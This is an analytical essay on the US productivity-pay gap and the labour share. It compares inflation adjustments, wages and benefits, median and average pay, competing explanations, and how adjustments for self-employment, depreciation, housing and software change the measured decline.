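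On this view, a fall in labour's terms of trade is a real loss to workers. If rent and medical care take a growing share of their pay, workers benefit little from pay keeping up with the price of business goods such as servers. A study that used only output prices could find that pay had fully matched productivity even if most households saw little improvement in their living standards.

This measure cannot show what is responsible for the loss. A rise in consumer prices relative to output prices may come from oil producers, a housing shortage or a flaw in the index. None of these is a decision by employers to hold down pay, and higher minimum wages or stronger unions would not reverse them. Owners of capital also pay consumer prices when they spend their profits, so the loss isn't a transfer from workers to owners.

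The two arguments are compatible because they answer different questions. Combining the two, as the official figures do, is also legitimate for measuring how much of the growth in output has turned into purchasing power. But it is a mistake to read the whole gap as money that employers withheld.

### Using one consumer index for both

The Economic Policy Institute uses consumer prices to adjust both pay and productivity for inflation. Its August 2021 method converts net output per hour back into current dollars using the output price index, then divides by a consumer price index. The institute calls the result "effective" productivity, meaning the amount of consumption an hour's output could buy.

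In the notation of the first section, if we adjust both measures with the same price index, C, productivity is Y / (C × H) and average pay is W / (C × H). Dividing average pay by productivity cancels C and leaves W / Y, the labour share, so any difference between consumer and output prices no longer affects the gap. If we use typical pay instead of average pay, the gap also reflects inequality among workers, but still not that price difference.

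The Economic Policy Institute adjusts net productivity for inflation using consumer prices instead of output prices, which lowers its measured growth. For 1979 to 2019, the institute's annual growth rates compound to about 60 percent at consumer prices and 72 percent at output prices, so this choice reduces the headline gap by about 12 percentage points. This is a fair way to isolate inequality, and it answers the objection that the institute's chart uses different price indexes for pay and productivity. However, the resulting gap leaves out what workers lost because consumer prices rose faster than output prices.

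The match was imperfect in 2021 because the institute used a separate, faster-rising index for the health benefits in the pay line. Winship criticises the charts of three groups, including the institute, and objects to this exception, but says the institute comes closest of the three to a like-for-like comparison.

### The move to a chained index

Winship quotes earlier Economic Policy Institute figures showing that productivity grew 65 percent and pay grew 15 percent from 1979 to 2022. The institute's July 2026 tracker implies growth of about 80 percent in productivity and 27 percent in pay between the last quarter of 1979 and the last quarter of 2022. The earlier edition adjusts for inflation with the CPI-U-RS, while the current one uses what the institute calls an extended chained CPI-U.

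The extension is necessary because the chained CPI has no data before December 1999. The Economic Policy Institute's *Price indexes* (2025) lists the series used for earlier years: the CPI-U-RS, then the older CPI-U-X1, and finally the CPI-U. Since the CPI-U-RS covers the 1980s and 1990s in both editions, the switch should affect only growth after 1999. Consistent with this, the older annual figures in the institute's *Productivity-Pay Gap* and the current tracker both show productivity growing about 117 percent between 1948 and 1979.

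The effect can be estimated from the Pew figures. Between December 1999 and December 2025, the CPI-U-RS rose about 7.8 percent more than the chained CPI. If the difference built up evenly, it had reached nearly 7 percent by 2022. Raising the earlier levels of productivity and pay by that proportion gives the second row of this table.

| | Productivity | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier edition, 1979–2022, annual averages | 65% | 15% |
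| Chained index after 1999 (estimate) | +11 points | +8 points |
| Other revisions (remainder) | +2 points | +3 points |
| Fourth quarters instead of annual averages | +2 points | +1 point |
| July 2026 tracker, end of 1979 to end of 2022 | 80% | 27% |

The new deflator thus accounts for roughly 11 of the 15 points added to productivity growth and 8 of the 12 added to pay growth. If the whole 7.8 percent difference had already appeared by 2022, the deflator would account for about 13 and 9 points, so the estimate does not depend much on when the difference appeared.

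The change of deflator may not explain all of the rise in the pay figure. In the current edition, compensation in 2022 relative to 1979 is about 9 percent higher than the level Winship quotes, and productivity is about 8 percent higher, based on annual averages. A change of deflator applied equally to both would have raised them by the same proportion. The small difference may come from the treatment of health benefits. The 2021 description of the method specifies a separate health index, but the July 2026 description mentions only "inflation-adjusted estimates for benefits". If the institute has dropped the separate index, that would have raised the pay figure by more than the productivity figure. Revisions to the underlying pay data could have the same effect.

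The chained index is the better measure for the years it covers, and the Census Bureau has also adopted it for incomes from 2000 onwards. But in the spliced index, a correction raises growth after 1999 by about 0.3 percentage points a year and leaves earlier growth unchanged, which makes recent decades look slightly better compared with the 1980s and 1990s.

The switch hardly affects the gap itself. The ratio of the productivity level to the pay level rose 43 percent from 1979 to 2022 in the earlier edition and 42 percent in the current one. Adjusting both pay and productivity with the same price index does not change this ratio.

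## Should wages or total compensation be counted, and for which workers?

Counting benefits narrows the gap between productivity and the median worker's pay only slightly. Between 1973 and 2022, the median private-sector employee's hourly wage rose 33 percent after adjusting for consumer prices, while median hourly compensation, which includes benefits, rose 40 percent, according to Winship. Adjusted for output prices instead, compensation rose 50 percent, still less than half of the 111 percent rise in productivity.

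### How the benefit share has changed

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026) puts benefits at 30.1 percent of private employers' labour costs in March 2026. The Economic Policy Institute gave a figure of 19.7 percent for the whole economy in 2014. The figures differ mostly because the government survey counts paid leave, overtime premiums and bonuses as benefits, while the institute counts only insurance, pensions and social insurance contributions. By the institute's definition, the 2026 figure would be about 18 percent.

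Wages and total compensation grow at the same rate unless benefits' share of compensation changes. By the institute's figures, that share rose from 7.2 percent in 1947 to 18.3 percent in 1979, and then only to 19.7 percent in 2014. So the ratio of compensation to wages rose about 14 percent in the first period, but less than 2 percent in the second.

Most of the difference between Winship's 33 and 40 percent probably arose in the 1970s. In the Economic Policy Institute's *Decomposing the growing wedges between productivity and median pay since 1973*, median wages fell 0.47 percent a year from 1973 to 1979, while median compensation rose 0.12 percent. Over the next forty years the two grew at almost the same rate, 0.35 and 0.38 percent a year. Dean Baker, writing for CEPR, dates the shift towards benefits mostly to the 1980s and 1990s, but the institute's figures show a small shift up to 1995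 that had largely reversed by 2000. Using wages alone therefore makes little difference in a study of the median worker that starts in 1979, but would miss a good deal of pay growth in one that starts in the 1940s.

### Are benefits worth what they cost?

A dollar spent on health insurance costs an employer as much as a dollar of wages. Winship argues that employers therefore don't care which form pay takes, and would have no reason to offer benefits if workers preferred cash. On this view, any comparison of pay with productivity should count benefits, including the payroll taxes that employers must pay.

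Total compensation is the right measure of what labour costs, but workers may value benefits at less than their full cost, partly because the tax system favours benefits over wages. Suppose an employer can spend $100 on wages, of which the worker keeps $70 after tax, or $100 on untaxed insurance that the worker values at $80. The worker will choose the insurance, even though it is worth $20 less to them than it costs.

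Rising medical prices are a bigger problem. If an employer's premium doubles from $3 to $6 an hour because the same care costs twice as much, the worker has gained nothing. But if general prices rise only 50 percent over the same period, adjusting the premium with a general index makes it look like a real raise of a third. Winship argued in an earlier column for the Manhattan Institute that adjusting compensation for inflation removes pure price increases in health care, but a general index removes only the part of those increases that matches general inflation.

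This is why the Economic Policy Institute's 2015 method used a separate medical index for health benefits. Winship calls this double counting, because the consumer price index already includes health care. The institute had pointed out that the consumer price index gives health care a very small weight, since it mainly covers what households pay themselves rather than what employers pay for them. If so, the double counting is small. The medical index is better for judging living standards, provided it allows for improvements in treatment. How much care a premium buys doesn't matter when comparing labour costs with the value of output.

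### Who receives the benefits

Benefits are much less evenly spread than wages. The table shows what private employers spent per hour of work in March 2026 on jobs near the bottom, middle and top of the wage distribution.

| | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages and salaries | $14.88 | $24.15 | $60.39 |
| Legally required benefits | $1.57 | $2.75 | $6.16 |
| Health insurance | $0.70 | $3.36 | $6.31 |
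| Retirement and savings | $0.10 | $0.82 | $4.20 |
| Paid leave | $0.48 | $2.24 | $8.04 |
| Overtime, bonuses and other insurance | $0.33 | $1.46 | $4.60 |
| Total compensation | $18.06 | $34.78 | $89.70 |
| Benefits as share of total | 18% | 31% | 33% |

Wages at the 90th percentile are 4.1 times those at the 10th, and total compensation is 5.0 times as high. The law requires about half of the benefits at the bottom. The 70 cents for health insurance is an average over all jobs in that band, including those with no coverage, so the average for jobs with coverage is higher. In June 2026, benefits also made up a smaller share of compensation for part-time workers (20.0 percent) than for full-time workers (31.5 percent), according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

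Most estimates of median compensation assume that the median worker gets the same benefit share as the average worker, and Baker acknowledges making this assumption. These figures help test it. In 2026 the two shares are close, at 31 percent for the median worker and 30 percent for the average, but the assumption would be badly wrong for low-paid workers.

Benefits have also become more unequal over time. Pierce (2001), in *Compensation Inequality*, found that between 1981 and 1997 employers' spending on leave, pensions and health insurance fell for low-wage workers and rose for high-wage workers. Monaco and Pierce (2015), in *Compensation inequality*, extended the comparison to 2007–2014, using the Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey of employers. They adjusted all figures for consumer prices and left out legally required benefits.

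At the 90th percentile of private-sector wages, the hourly wage barely changed, but compensation rose by $2.42, to $56.73, mainly because employers spent more on health insurance and retirement. At the 10th percentile, compensation fell by 32 cents, to $9.30, almost entirely because wages fell. A comparison of wages alone would have missed most of the growth in inequality in those years.

The result for the median is harder to interpret. The median wage fell by 70 cents, to $16.98, while employers' health insurance costs rose by 32 cents. Monaco and Pierce conclude that the higher insurance costs offset the fall in wages, because the remaining 41-cent fall in compensation was not statistically distinguishable from zero. By their estimates, though, the extra insurance spending made up less than half of the lost wages. Its value to workers may have been smaller still, depending on how much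 of the increase in premiums paid for more or better care.

### Mean, median and nonsupervisory pay

Three measures stand in for ordinary pay, and each comes from a different source.

| Measure | Source | Whose pay | Available from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | National accounts and productivity statistics | Everyone, including executives | Late 1940s | Rises even if only top pay rises |
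| Median | Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of households | The employee in the middle | 1973 | No data on benefits |
| Production and nonsupervisory average | Current Employment Statistics, a monthly survey of employers | About four-fifths of private-sector employees | 1948, using production workers alone before 1964 | No data on benefits, and no supervisors or government staff |

The mean is a poor guide to most workers' pay because wages at the top have grown faster than other wages. The Economic Policy Institute's 2015 briefing reports that the wages of the top 1 percent of earners grew 167 percent between 1973 and 2013, raising their share of all wages from 6.8 to 13.2 percent. The institute's reply to Sherk, *American pay and productivity for typical workers*, attributes nearly all of the difference between the two sides' findings to whether they use average or typical pay.

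The median is the natural measure of the typical worker's pay, and the institute prefers it where the data allow. Its main chart uses the nonsupervisory average because that series goes back to 1948. In 2014, nonsupervisory compensation was $25.49 an hour, about 22 percent above the median, so the group still includes many well-paid employees. But between 1973 and 2014, nonsupervisory and median compensation grew by almost the same amount, 9.2 and 8.7 percent. Winship compared a closely related series for production workers with the median and found that both ended at the same point in 2022. The disagreement between the two sides therefore does not come from the choice between these measures.

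Median compensation and nonsupervisory pay may have tracked each other less closely in recent years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Compensation Percentiles* provides the most direct measure of the median worker's compensation. It ranks jobs by wage and averages the actual benefit costs of those near the middle. After adjustment for consumer prices, median compensation by this measure rose about 4 percent, from $35.67 an hour in March 2009 to $37.01 in March 2026. The nonsupervisory pay line in the Economic Policy Institute's tracker rose about 15 percent over the same period. The two measures use different consumer price indexes, which probably explains four or five points of the eleven-point gap. The government figure also includes state and local employees and comes from a sample survey, so the rest of the gap may not reflect a real divergence. Still, it is a reason not to treat the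 two measures as interchangeable over short periods.

### How a changing workforce moves the median

None of these measures tracks the same people over time. The median worker in 2022 is whoever was in the middle of the pay distribution that year, so median pay can change when the makeup of the workforce changes, even if nobody's pay rises or falls.

In Winship's figures, median compensation for workers aged 25 to 54 rose 32 percent between 1973 and 2022. It rose more within every racial and ethnic group, by 38 percent for non-Hispanic white workers, 43 percent for non-Hispanic Black workers, 36 percent for Hispanic workers and 69 percent for workers in all other groups. The overall median rose less because lower-paid groups became a larger part of the workforce.

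Changes in age and education can have the opposite effect. Workers tend to earn more as they gain experience and schooling, so median pay should rise as the workforce becomes older and better educated, even if employers pay no more for the same experience and schooling. According to the Economic Policy Institute, the median low-wage worker was 32.4 years old in 1979 and 35.1 in 2014. Over the same period, the share of low-wage workers who had attended college rose from 25 to 45 percent. Part of the measured growth in pay therefore comes from additional schooling and experience. Restricting the sample to ages 25 to 54, as Winship does, removes some of the effect of age but none of the effect of education.

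The difference between women and men is much larger than any of these. In the same age range, women's median compensation rose 68 percent and men's 16 percent. Women at the 10th percentile of the female distribution gained 59 percent, more than the 48 percent gained by men at the 90th percentile of the male distribution. Women became better educated and more experienced, and they entered occupations that had largely excluded them. A single median for both sexes hides women's rapid progress and men's near-stagnation.

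### Why the median worker fell behind

The critics of the gap and the Economic Policy Institute agree that the median worker's pay has lagged well behind average productivity. Winship's figures show productivity rising 111 percent and median compensation 50 percent from 1973 to 2022. The text gives the starting year as 1948, but this must be a slip, because the chart sets both series to 100 in 1973 and productivity had roughly quadrupled since 1948.

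Winship suspects that the median worker's own productivity lagged, based largely on comparisons between firms. De Loecker, Obermeier and Van Reenen, whom Winship cites, ranked British workers by their employer's productivity from 1996 to 2016. Employer productivity did not grow for the median worker, rose nearly 50 percent for the worker at the 90th percentile and fell nearly 20 percent for the worker at the 10th. Wages diverged between firms in a similar way. In American research by Wallskog and colleagues, also cited by Winship, a rise in a firm's productivity raised everyone's pay, and raised the highest earners' pay the most.

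This evidence shows that pay depends on where people work, but it is much weaker evidence on whether pay reflects what each person contributes. If a cleaner earns more because the company's engineers designed a better product, the company is sharing its success with someone whose work has not changed. Winship infers that the top earners in productive firms are more productive, since it would be odd for those firms to overpay them. But that assumes pay matches contribution, which is the point in dispute.

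Winship also argues that men lost ground because they had been concentrated in manufacturing, where productivity is high, and moved into services, where it is lower. The institute's figures by sector make this hard to accept as it stands. From 1973 to 2014, productivity per full-time worker grew 4.6 percent a year in manufacturing and 1.0 percent in private services, but the Baumol effect kept compensation growing at similar rates, 1.4 and 1.1 percent. A man who left a factory for a service job could still have taken a pay cut if factories paid a premium. Baker thinks they did, and blames trade policy for removing the premium by exposing manufacturing workers to low-wage competition abroad while protecting doctors and dentists.

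The other part of Winship's account is the loss of "breadwinner rents", the paper's term for the premium that men earned because employers and unions expected them to support a family. As married women took jobs, the reason for the premium weakened, and men's pay stagnated until the premium was gone. The timing fits reasonably well, since Winship estimates that median pay had fallen back in line with productivity by 1992, and men's pay began a sustained rise a few years later. Incomes from 1947 to 1960 also show a trace of the premium, with the median growing faster than the mean among employed men but not among women. Winship concedes that direct evidence is scarce.

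If the breadwinner premium had disappeared by the 1990s, however, its loss cannot explain why the gap kept widening afterwards. In the institute's decomposition, which adjusts both productivity and pay for consumer prices, the median worker's pay fell behind productivity by 0.79 percentage points a year from 2000 to 2019, the same as the average for 1979 to 2019. The explanation also doesn't account for the lag in women's pay, since women had no breadwinner premium to lose. In Winship's own chart, the median woman's compensation kept pace with productivity until 2003 and then fell behind, ending 84 percent above its 1973 level.

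The Economic Policy Institute blames policies that weakened workers' bargaining power. *The widening productivity-pay gap* also includes deregulation, globalisation and tax cuts for high earners among these policies. The institute's best evidence is that nearly all of the median worker's pay gains between 1973 and 2014 came between 1995 and 2002, when employers had trouble finding staff for much of that period. But unequal pay growth also widened the gap fastest in the late 1990s, so low unemployment evidently raised ordinary workers' pay without stopping inequality from growing.

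Women's gains are also hard for the institute to explain. A general loss of bargaining power should have held back low-paid women at least as much as men, unless better education and wider access to jobs more than made up for it. That is plausible, but it means that policy and bargaining power cannot fully explain the changes in pay.

The accounts overlap more than their authors suggest. Oren Cass, replying for American Compass, notes that Winship's history of mid-century pay gives social norms and workers' power a large role in setting wages. Unions helped to win the breadwinner premium, and Winship counts the decline of organised labour among the causes of men's losses. He even suggests that top earners may have captured part of what men lost. Baker argues that patent law, financial regulation and corporate governance determine how productive a software founder or an executive appears to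 be. If so, unequal productivity growth could be real and still result from policy.

Better evidence would measure workers' output separately from their pay. In jobs where employers record individual output, such as sales or call-centre work, researchers could check whether the middle worker fell as far behind the best workers in output as in pay. Records that follow people between employers would also help. If the same person earns much more after moving to a more productive firm, the firm accounts for part of the difference in pay, although the person might also produce more there with better equipment.

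Researchers could also study changes in minimum wages or union coverage. If employers already pay workers what they contribute, forcing wages up should reduce employment. If pay rises and employment holds steady, employers could probably have paid more before. To test the breadwinner account, researchers could compare men in the same occupation and region across places where wives entered paid work at different times. If the account is right, men's pay should have stagnated first where wives took jobs earliest, even where union membership and the minimum wage had not changed.

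## How is the labour share measured, and how far has it fallen?

Workers in American nonfarm businesses received 52.7 percent of the value of the sector's output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). In September the bureau had announced a record low of 52.8 percent for the second quarter. In another official series, employee compensation was 49.6 percent of gross domestic income, the total income from production, in the third quarter. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that 2026 is on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929.

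The first series leaves out about a quarter of the economy, including government and housing, and adds an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their work. The second covers the whole economy but counts only employees' pay. News reports often call the first series workers' share of "national income", which makes the two easy to confuse.

Falling below 50 percent has no particular economic meaning. Karabarbounis (2023), in *Perspectives on the Labor Share*, sets out the national accounts for 2019, when employees' compensation came to $11,448 billion. Dividing that one sum by different totals gives very different shares:

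| Compensation as a share of | Total ($ billion) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gross domestic product | 21,521 | 53% |
| The same, less taxes on production | 19,968 | 57% |
| Also less self-employment income | 18,414 | 62% |
| Also less depreciation | 14,934 | 77% |

Taxes on production, such as sales taxes and import duties, go to the government, and self-employment income is a mixture of pay and profit. Leaving both out of the total is equivalent to assuming that they are split between workers and owners in the same proportion as other income. If both were as large relative to the economy in 2026 as in 2019, leaving them out would raise the 49.6 percent figure to about 58 percent.

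Both series have fallen a long way. The nonfarm business share was 66.2 percent at the end of 1960 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*) and still 63.9 percent at the start of 2000 (Popular Information, *A new low for American workers*). S&P Global (2026) puts its average at 62.4 percent in the 1980s, 61.7 percent in the 1990s and 55.5 percent since the start of 2020. Compensation's share of gross domestic income fell from 58 percent in 1980 to 51.4 percent in the third quarter of 2025 (Axios, 2026, *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers*).

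ITIF's *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income* disputes recent headlines by pointing out that not all of what workers lose goes to profits. In figures from Axios, compensation's share fell 6.6 points while corporate profits rose from 7.2 to 11.7 percent of income, a rise equal to about two-thirds of the fall.

### Revisions and the past year

The first estimates for a quarter are unreliable. In May 2026, Indeed Hiring Lab reported a first-quarter labour share of 54.1 percent, the lowest on record at the time. Four weeks later, the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered the figure to 53.7 percent. In November, the agency revised its data going back to 2021, and the new tables imply a first-quarter share of about 54.0 percent.

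That last figure is a calculation. The labour share moves in proportion to unit labour costs (compensation per unit of output) divided by the output price index, and the agency's November release gives both. The same method fills in the last column here:

| Quarter of 2026 | First estimate | Second estimate | Implied by November tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 54.1% | 53.7% | 54.0% |
| Second | 52.9% | 52.8% | 53.4% |
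| Third | 53.0% | 52.7% | 53.0% |

Revisions can also undo record lows. Fortune (2026) reported a record low labour share of 53.8 percent for the third quarter of 2025. A few months later, 54.1 percent was announced as the lowest ever, so the earlier figure must have been revised upwards. Quartz (2026) reported that the estimate of growth in unit labour costs for the last quarter of 2025 went from 4.6 percent to 2.1 percent in June. In November it stood at 4.7 percent.

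Compensation data are a large part of the problem. Karabarbounis explains in an appendix that their main source is a census of employers' payroll records covering about 97 percent of nonfarm pay, but the census arrives months after the quarter ends. Revisions may therefore erase a quarterly change of half a point, though they will not erase a fall of ten points since 2000.

Rising prices also explain much of the past year's fall. Jared Bernstein, in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* (2026), calculates the percentage change in the share as roughly growth in hourly compensation minus inflation minus productivity growth. Inflation must be measured using output prices. In the November tables, hourly compensation rose 4.5 percent over the year to the third quarter, output prices rose 4.1 percent and productivity rose 2.1 percent. The share therefore fell by about 1.7 percent, or 0.9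 percentage points.

A year earlier the three figures were 4.2, 2.7 and 2.7 percent, and the share fell more slowly. The fall has since sped up because prices rose faster, even though productivity growth slowed. Pay often takes time to catch up with a burst of inflation, so part of the latest record low may be temporary.

### Six versions of the long decline

Karabarbounis calculated the American labour share in six ways. He fitted the trend by four methods because the choice of first and last year greatly affects the result. The first column below gives the middle result. All figures are in percentage points.

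| Measure | Total trend, 1946–2022 | Per decade, 1946–70 | Per decade, 1971–95 | Per decade, 1996–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole economy, self-employed have the same labour share as others | −6.5 | −0.2 | −1.6 | −1.8 |
| Whole economy, self-employed earn employees' hourly pay | −9.3 | −0.9 | −1.1 | −2.3 |
| First measure, without housing | −4.5 | 0.3 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| First measure, without government | −8.4 | −1.3 | −1.6 | −2.0 |
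| First measure, with a return on government assets | −5.1 | −0.3 | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| Corporations only | −7.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −3.3 |

All six versions fall over the whole period, by 4.5 to 9.3 points. They differ most in the decades before 1995. After that, each falls by about two points a decade or more.

### Income that is part pay and part profit

Official statisticians divide self-employed people's income between labour and capital by assuming that the self-employed earn the same hourly pay as employees. Karabarbounis prefers to assume that their income divides in the same proportions as other income.

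Suppose a self-employed lawyer works 2,000 hours a year and makes $400,000, while employees in the sector average $50 an hour and the labour share elsewhere is 62 percent. The official method applies the employees' hourly pay to the lawyer's hours and counts $100,000 as labour income. The alternative applies the 62 percent share to the lawyer's income and counts $248,000. If the incomes of high-earning self-employed professionals grow faster than employees' pay, the official method counts all of the excess as capital income.

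Switching methods reduces the post-war decline from 9.3 to 6.5 points, or by about 30 percent. *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share* (Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin, 2013) similarly attributes about a third of the fall in the official series, over a shorter period, to how that series treats the self-employed. The alternative isn't obviously right either, since a plumber with a van doesn't use capital the way a carmaker does. But it avoids crediting self-employed people with more labour income than their total income, which the official method can do when they earn little.

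The same ambiguity exists inside companies whose owners also work there. American tax law has encouraged many of them to organise as "pass-through" businesses, whose profits go straight onto the owners' personal tax returns. A dentist who once took $500,000 as salary might now take $200,000 as salary and $300,000 as profit. The statistics would then count that $300,000 as capital income instead of labour income, even though the dentist does the same work for the same money. The tax authorities require owners to pay themselves a "reasonable wage", but Platypus Economics' *No, the K-shaped economy isn't over* describes this as a loose constraint. Owners of ordinary corporations can have the opposite incentive, to report more of their income as wages.

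*The Rise of Pass-Throughs and the Decline of the Labor Share* (Smith, Yagan, Zidar and colleagues) estimates the effect by reclassifying business activity under the legal form it would have taken before the Tax Reform Act of 1986. This adjustment removes a third of the fall in the corporate labour share between 1978 and 2017. Most of the adjustment is in mid-sized service firms.

The third of the decline that Elsby and colleagues attributed to measurement concerns unincorporated self-employment in the official series. Smith and colleagues studied corporations, where that problem does not arise, so the two estimates cannot be added to conclude that two-thirds of the decline is an artefact.

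Counting owners' profits as pay is reasonable for measuring how much income comes from work. But as Bernstein points out, pass-through income goes mostly to people at the top of the distribution. The correction therefore raises the measured labour share by adding the profits of well-paid dentists, lawyers and fund managers, and adds little to the typical worker's income.

### Depreciation

Depreciation has become a larger share of output as businesses have moved from buildings towards software and computers. This lowers the gross labour share even if owners have no more to spend than before.

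In this invented economy, output doubles and depreciation rises from 10 to 16 percent of it:

| | Early year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Output | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Depreciation | $100 | $320 |
| Net output | $900 | $1,680 |
| Compensation | $630 | $1,170 |
| Gross labour share (compensation / output) | 63.0% | 58.5% |
| Net labour share (compensation / net output) | 70.0% | 69.6% |

The labour share of gross output falls 4.5 points, but the labour share of output net of depreciation falls only 0.4 points. Workers receive a smaller part of gross output, and nearly all of the difference goes to replacing equipment.

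Over the very long run, the net labour share of American corporations appears to have fallen less than the gross share. In Winship's current-dollar figures, corporations' net output in 2023 was 268 times its 1929 level and their total compensation was 263 times, so the net share fell by about 2 percent, or between one and two percentage points. Karabarbounis's gross corporate share fell 5.1 points between 1929 and 2022. The comparison is rough, but depreciation probably explains most of the difference. Bridgman (2018), in *Is Labor's Loss Capital's Gain?*, also found that the American net share had fallen less than the gross share.

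Karabarbounis nevertheless prefers the gross measure. Statisticians estimate depreciation from assumptions about how long assets last, so subtracting it adds error. Owners' income in a single year is also a poor guide to how well off they are, since they may be investing now to consume later.

The net share is the better guide to who can spend the economy's income, while the gross share is better for studying whether companies are replacing workers with capital. For example, a firm that swaps a clerk for software that lasts three years has replaced labour, even if the cost of renewing the software leaves its owners no richer.

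### Housing and government

Almost all the income from housing goes to capital, so the total labour share falls when housing grows faster than the rest of the economy. In Karabarbounis's industry figures, labour receives about 8 percent of value added in real estate, compared with 56 percent in manufacturing.

Leaving housing out cuts the post-war decline in the labour share from 6.5 to 4.5 points, more than any other single change to that measure does. One reason to leave it out is that statisticians have to estimate the rent on owner-occupied homes. Another is that many workers own homes, so it is misleading to treat that rent as income for a separate class of capitalists. But housing does not explain the recent decline, because between 1996 and 2022 the share fell slightly faster without housing (2.0 points a decade) than with it (1.8).

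Including government, by contrast, makes the measured decline smaller. In the national accounts, government makes no profit, so its output is counted as employees' pay plus depreciation. Excluding government raises the post-war decline to 8.4 points. If statisticians kept it in but credited public buildings and roads with a return, as they do private assets, the decline would be 5.1 points. Karabarbounis prefers to keep government in, because its employees' pay is part of how income is distributed, and not to add a return, because nobody knows what the right one would be.

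The official nonfarm business series already excludes both sectors, so the objection that housing distorts it does not apply.

### Software and research

Suppose a company sells $100 of goods, pays its workers $60, buys $10 of software and keeps $30. If statisticians treat the software as an everyday expense, like electricity, the company's contribution to output is $90 and its labour share is 67 percent. If they treat it as an investment, the contribution is $100 and the share is 60 percent. American statisticians used to treat software and research as expenses, but they now treat both as investments and have revised past decades to match. Since companies spend far more on both than they once did, the change lowers recent labour shares more than earlier ones.

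Koh, Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Zheng argued in *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital* (2020) that counting intellectual property products as capital in the national accounts explains the entire long decline in the labour share. Their adjustment has the largest effect of any.

Karabarbounis defends the current treatment because software and research, like machines, bring in income in later years, and that income belongs to whoever owns them. The paper also criticises a broader practice of leaving all investment out of the total. Suppose an economy produces $100, pays workers $60, pays owners $20 in dividends and invests $20. Without investment, labour's share is 60 out of 80, or 75 percent. If companies raise dividends to $30 and cut investment to $10, the share falls to 60 out of 90, or 67 percent, although production and pay are the same. (In the paper the share rises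 in this case, which must be a slip.) Because this measure changes with dividend policy, it isn't much use for studying production.

The defence is convincing, because a company that spends less on staff and more on software is paying out a smaller part of its income to workers. Koh and colleagues' finding is better read as showing where the decline happened than as disproving it. Their adjustment also overlaps with depreciation. Software loses its value within a few years, so the net share excludes much of the same income, and adding the two effects together would count that income twice.

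### Corporations only

Restricting the measure to corporations avoids several of these problems because it leaves out government, unincorporated businesses and most housing. It still covers between 50 and 60 percent of gross domestic product. This is one of two measures Karabarbounis prefers. The other is a whole-economy share that assumes self-employed income is split between labour and capital in the same proportions as other income.

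Using the corporate share changes the timing of the decline more than its size. This share was almost flat for half a century after 1946 and then fell 3.3 points a decade, faster than any of the other five measures. The pass-through correction would make that fall smaller, but even if a third of it came from owners relabelling their pay, the share would still have fallen by more than two points a decade.

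Outside the United States, the corporate sector is harder to isolate. Karabarbounis finds that the labour share fell in 13 of the 16 largest economies, and by 6.7 points in the median country between 1980 and 2019. These figures cover whole economies, including housing. Gutiérrez and Piton (2020), in *Revisiting the Global Decline of the (Non-housing) Labor Share*, showed that even corporate figures in many countries include housing and self-employed people. After removing both, they found a clear decline in the United States but fairly stable shares in most other advanced economies. Karabarbounis replies to such arguments that so many countries are unlikely to have had the same housing changes at the same time. But house prices and rents rose in many rich countries over these decades, so a common housing effect is quite possible.

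### The fall since 2019

Adjusting for self-employment, depreciation, housing, software or relabelled profits can shrink the long decline in the labour share, and some combinations of these adjustments would remove most of it. The years since 2019 are different, with compensation falling from about 53 percent of the economy's income in the 2019 accounts to 49.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, more than three points in seven years. The official nonfarm business tables imply a share of about 56.5 percent in 2017, nearly four points above their latest figure.

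Depreciation is unlikely to explain this. To keep the whole-economy net share at its 2019 level, depreciation would have had to rise from about 16 to about 22 percent of income. Corporate profits, which the national accounts measure after subtracting depreciation, also reached a record share of income in the third quarter, according to International Business Times.

Winship's net figures, which flatten the earlier trend the most, also show the recent fall. In nonfinancial corporations, net output and compensation grew by essentially the same proportion between 1929 and 2019. By 2023, net output was 29 times its 1929 level and compensation was 28.5 times, so labour's share had fallen by a little under 2 percent, all of it after 2019.

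Housing and unincorporated self-employment can't explain the fall in labour's share among nonfinancial corporations, because that sector excludes both. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that the sector's labour costs per unit of output fell 0.8 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, while profits per unit rose 18.7 percent.

Relabelled pay is harder to rule out, because the estimate by Smith and colleagues stops in 2017. But it could explain the whole fall since 2019 only if owners were reporting roughly $1.2 trillion a year more of their pay as profit than they did in 2019. For comparison, all self-employment income in the 2019 accounts was about $1.6 trillion.

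Taxes on production may matter more than these. A tariff raises the money value of output, but the proceeds go to the government, so it lowers the official labour share without changing how businesses divide their income. Tariffs rose sharply in 2025. Haver Analytics, a data company, removes these taxes and finds that the nonfarm business share fell from 69 percent in 2000 to 61 percent in 2022. It had not fallen further by the first quarter of 2026. The adjustment seems to remove much of the official fall after 2022, but not the earlier fall. Haver's data end before the two lowest official readings.

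None of the adjustments removes the whole fall since 2019. According to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said in a November 2026 speech that changes in how statisticians assign income explain part of the decline, but that a downward trend remains and became faster after the pandemic. The recent fall may still be a continuation of the older decline. On the blog Liberty Street Economics, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York compared the period after the pandemic with earlier ones. They found that the share responded to the business cycle much as before, and that shifts of activity between parts of the economy contributed about as much as they had before.

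### What measurement implies for the explanations

Economists usually attribute the decline to automation, market concentration, globalisation or workers' weaker bargaining power. Karabarbounis puts several of these into one formula, derived from a firm that chooses how much labour and capital to use:

labour share = 1 / (μ × θ) × [1 − α^σ × (A / (μ × R))^(σ − 1)]

Here μ is the firm's price divided by the cost of producing one more unit, and θ is the revenue an extra worker brings in divided by the wage. A is the productivity of capital, R is its cost, α is its weight in production, and σ measures how easily the firm can substitute capital for labour.

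Automation affects labour's share through the term in square brackets. If σ is above 1, better or cheaper capital leads firms to use so much more of it that labour's share falls. Weak bargaining power raises θ, and market concentration raises μ because firms with few competitors can charge more.

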